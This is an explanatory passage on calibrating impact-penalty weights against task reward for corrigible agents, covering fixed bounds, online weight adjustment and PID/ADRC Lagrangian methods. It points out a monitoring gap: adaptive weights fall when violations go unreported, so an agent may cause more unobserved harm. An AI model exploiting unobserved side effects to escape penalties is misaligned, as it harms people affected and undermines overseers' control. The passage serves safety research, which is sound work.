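If the designer wants avoiding impact to take absolute priority over the task, a minimum weight can be calculated from bounds on the penalty and the task reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses an AUP-style penalty between 0 and 1 and a task reward between $-B$ and $B$, so changing actions can gain the agent at most $2B$ of task reward. If every action with an impact has a penalty of at least $k$, any weight above $2B/k$ outweighs that gain. With $B = 1$ and $k = 0.05$, the weight must be above 40.

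Such a weight can be set before training, but it would also stop the agent from making an omelette. The weight grows without limit as the smallest impact that counts approaches zero. The paper assumes fixed weights in its proofs and leaves automatic calibration to future work.

The weight can also change in response to what the agent does. Overman and Bayati adjust the weight on an AUP-style penalty online so that the rate of observed violations meets a chosen target. In constrained reinforcement learning, the multiplier on a safety cost works similarly. It is learned, and it rises when the cost exceeds its limit (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

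Several methods try to make this adjustment less sensitive to units. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduced one that is invariant to the relative scales of reward and cost. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller intended to avoid the retuning that earlier methods need in each environment. The paper also divides the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$, which leaves the best policy unchanged but prevents a large weight from destabilizing training.

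These methods have the designer choose a target instead of a weight. A target rate of violations is easier to interpret than a weight, but a target amount of impact still requires the designer to choose a number in the units of the impact measure. A target rate works only if someone notices the violations, whereas impact penalties are meant to cover side effects that nobody thought to list. If nobody reports the broken vases, the controller will lower the weight, and the robot may break more of them.
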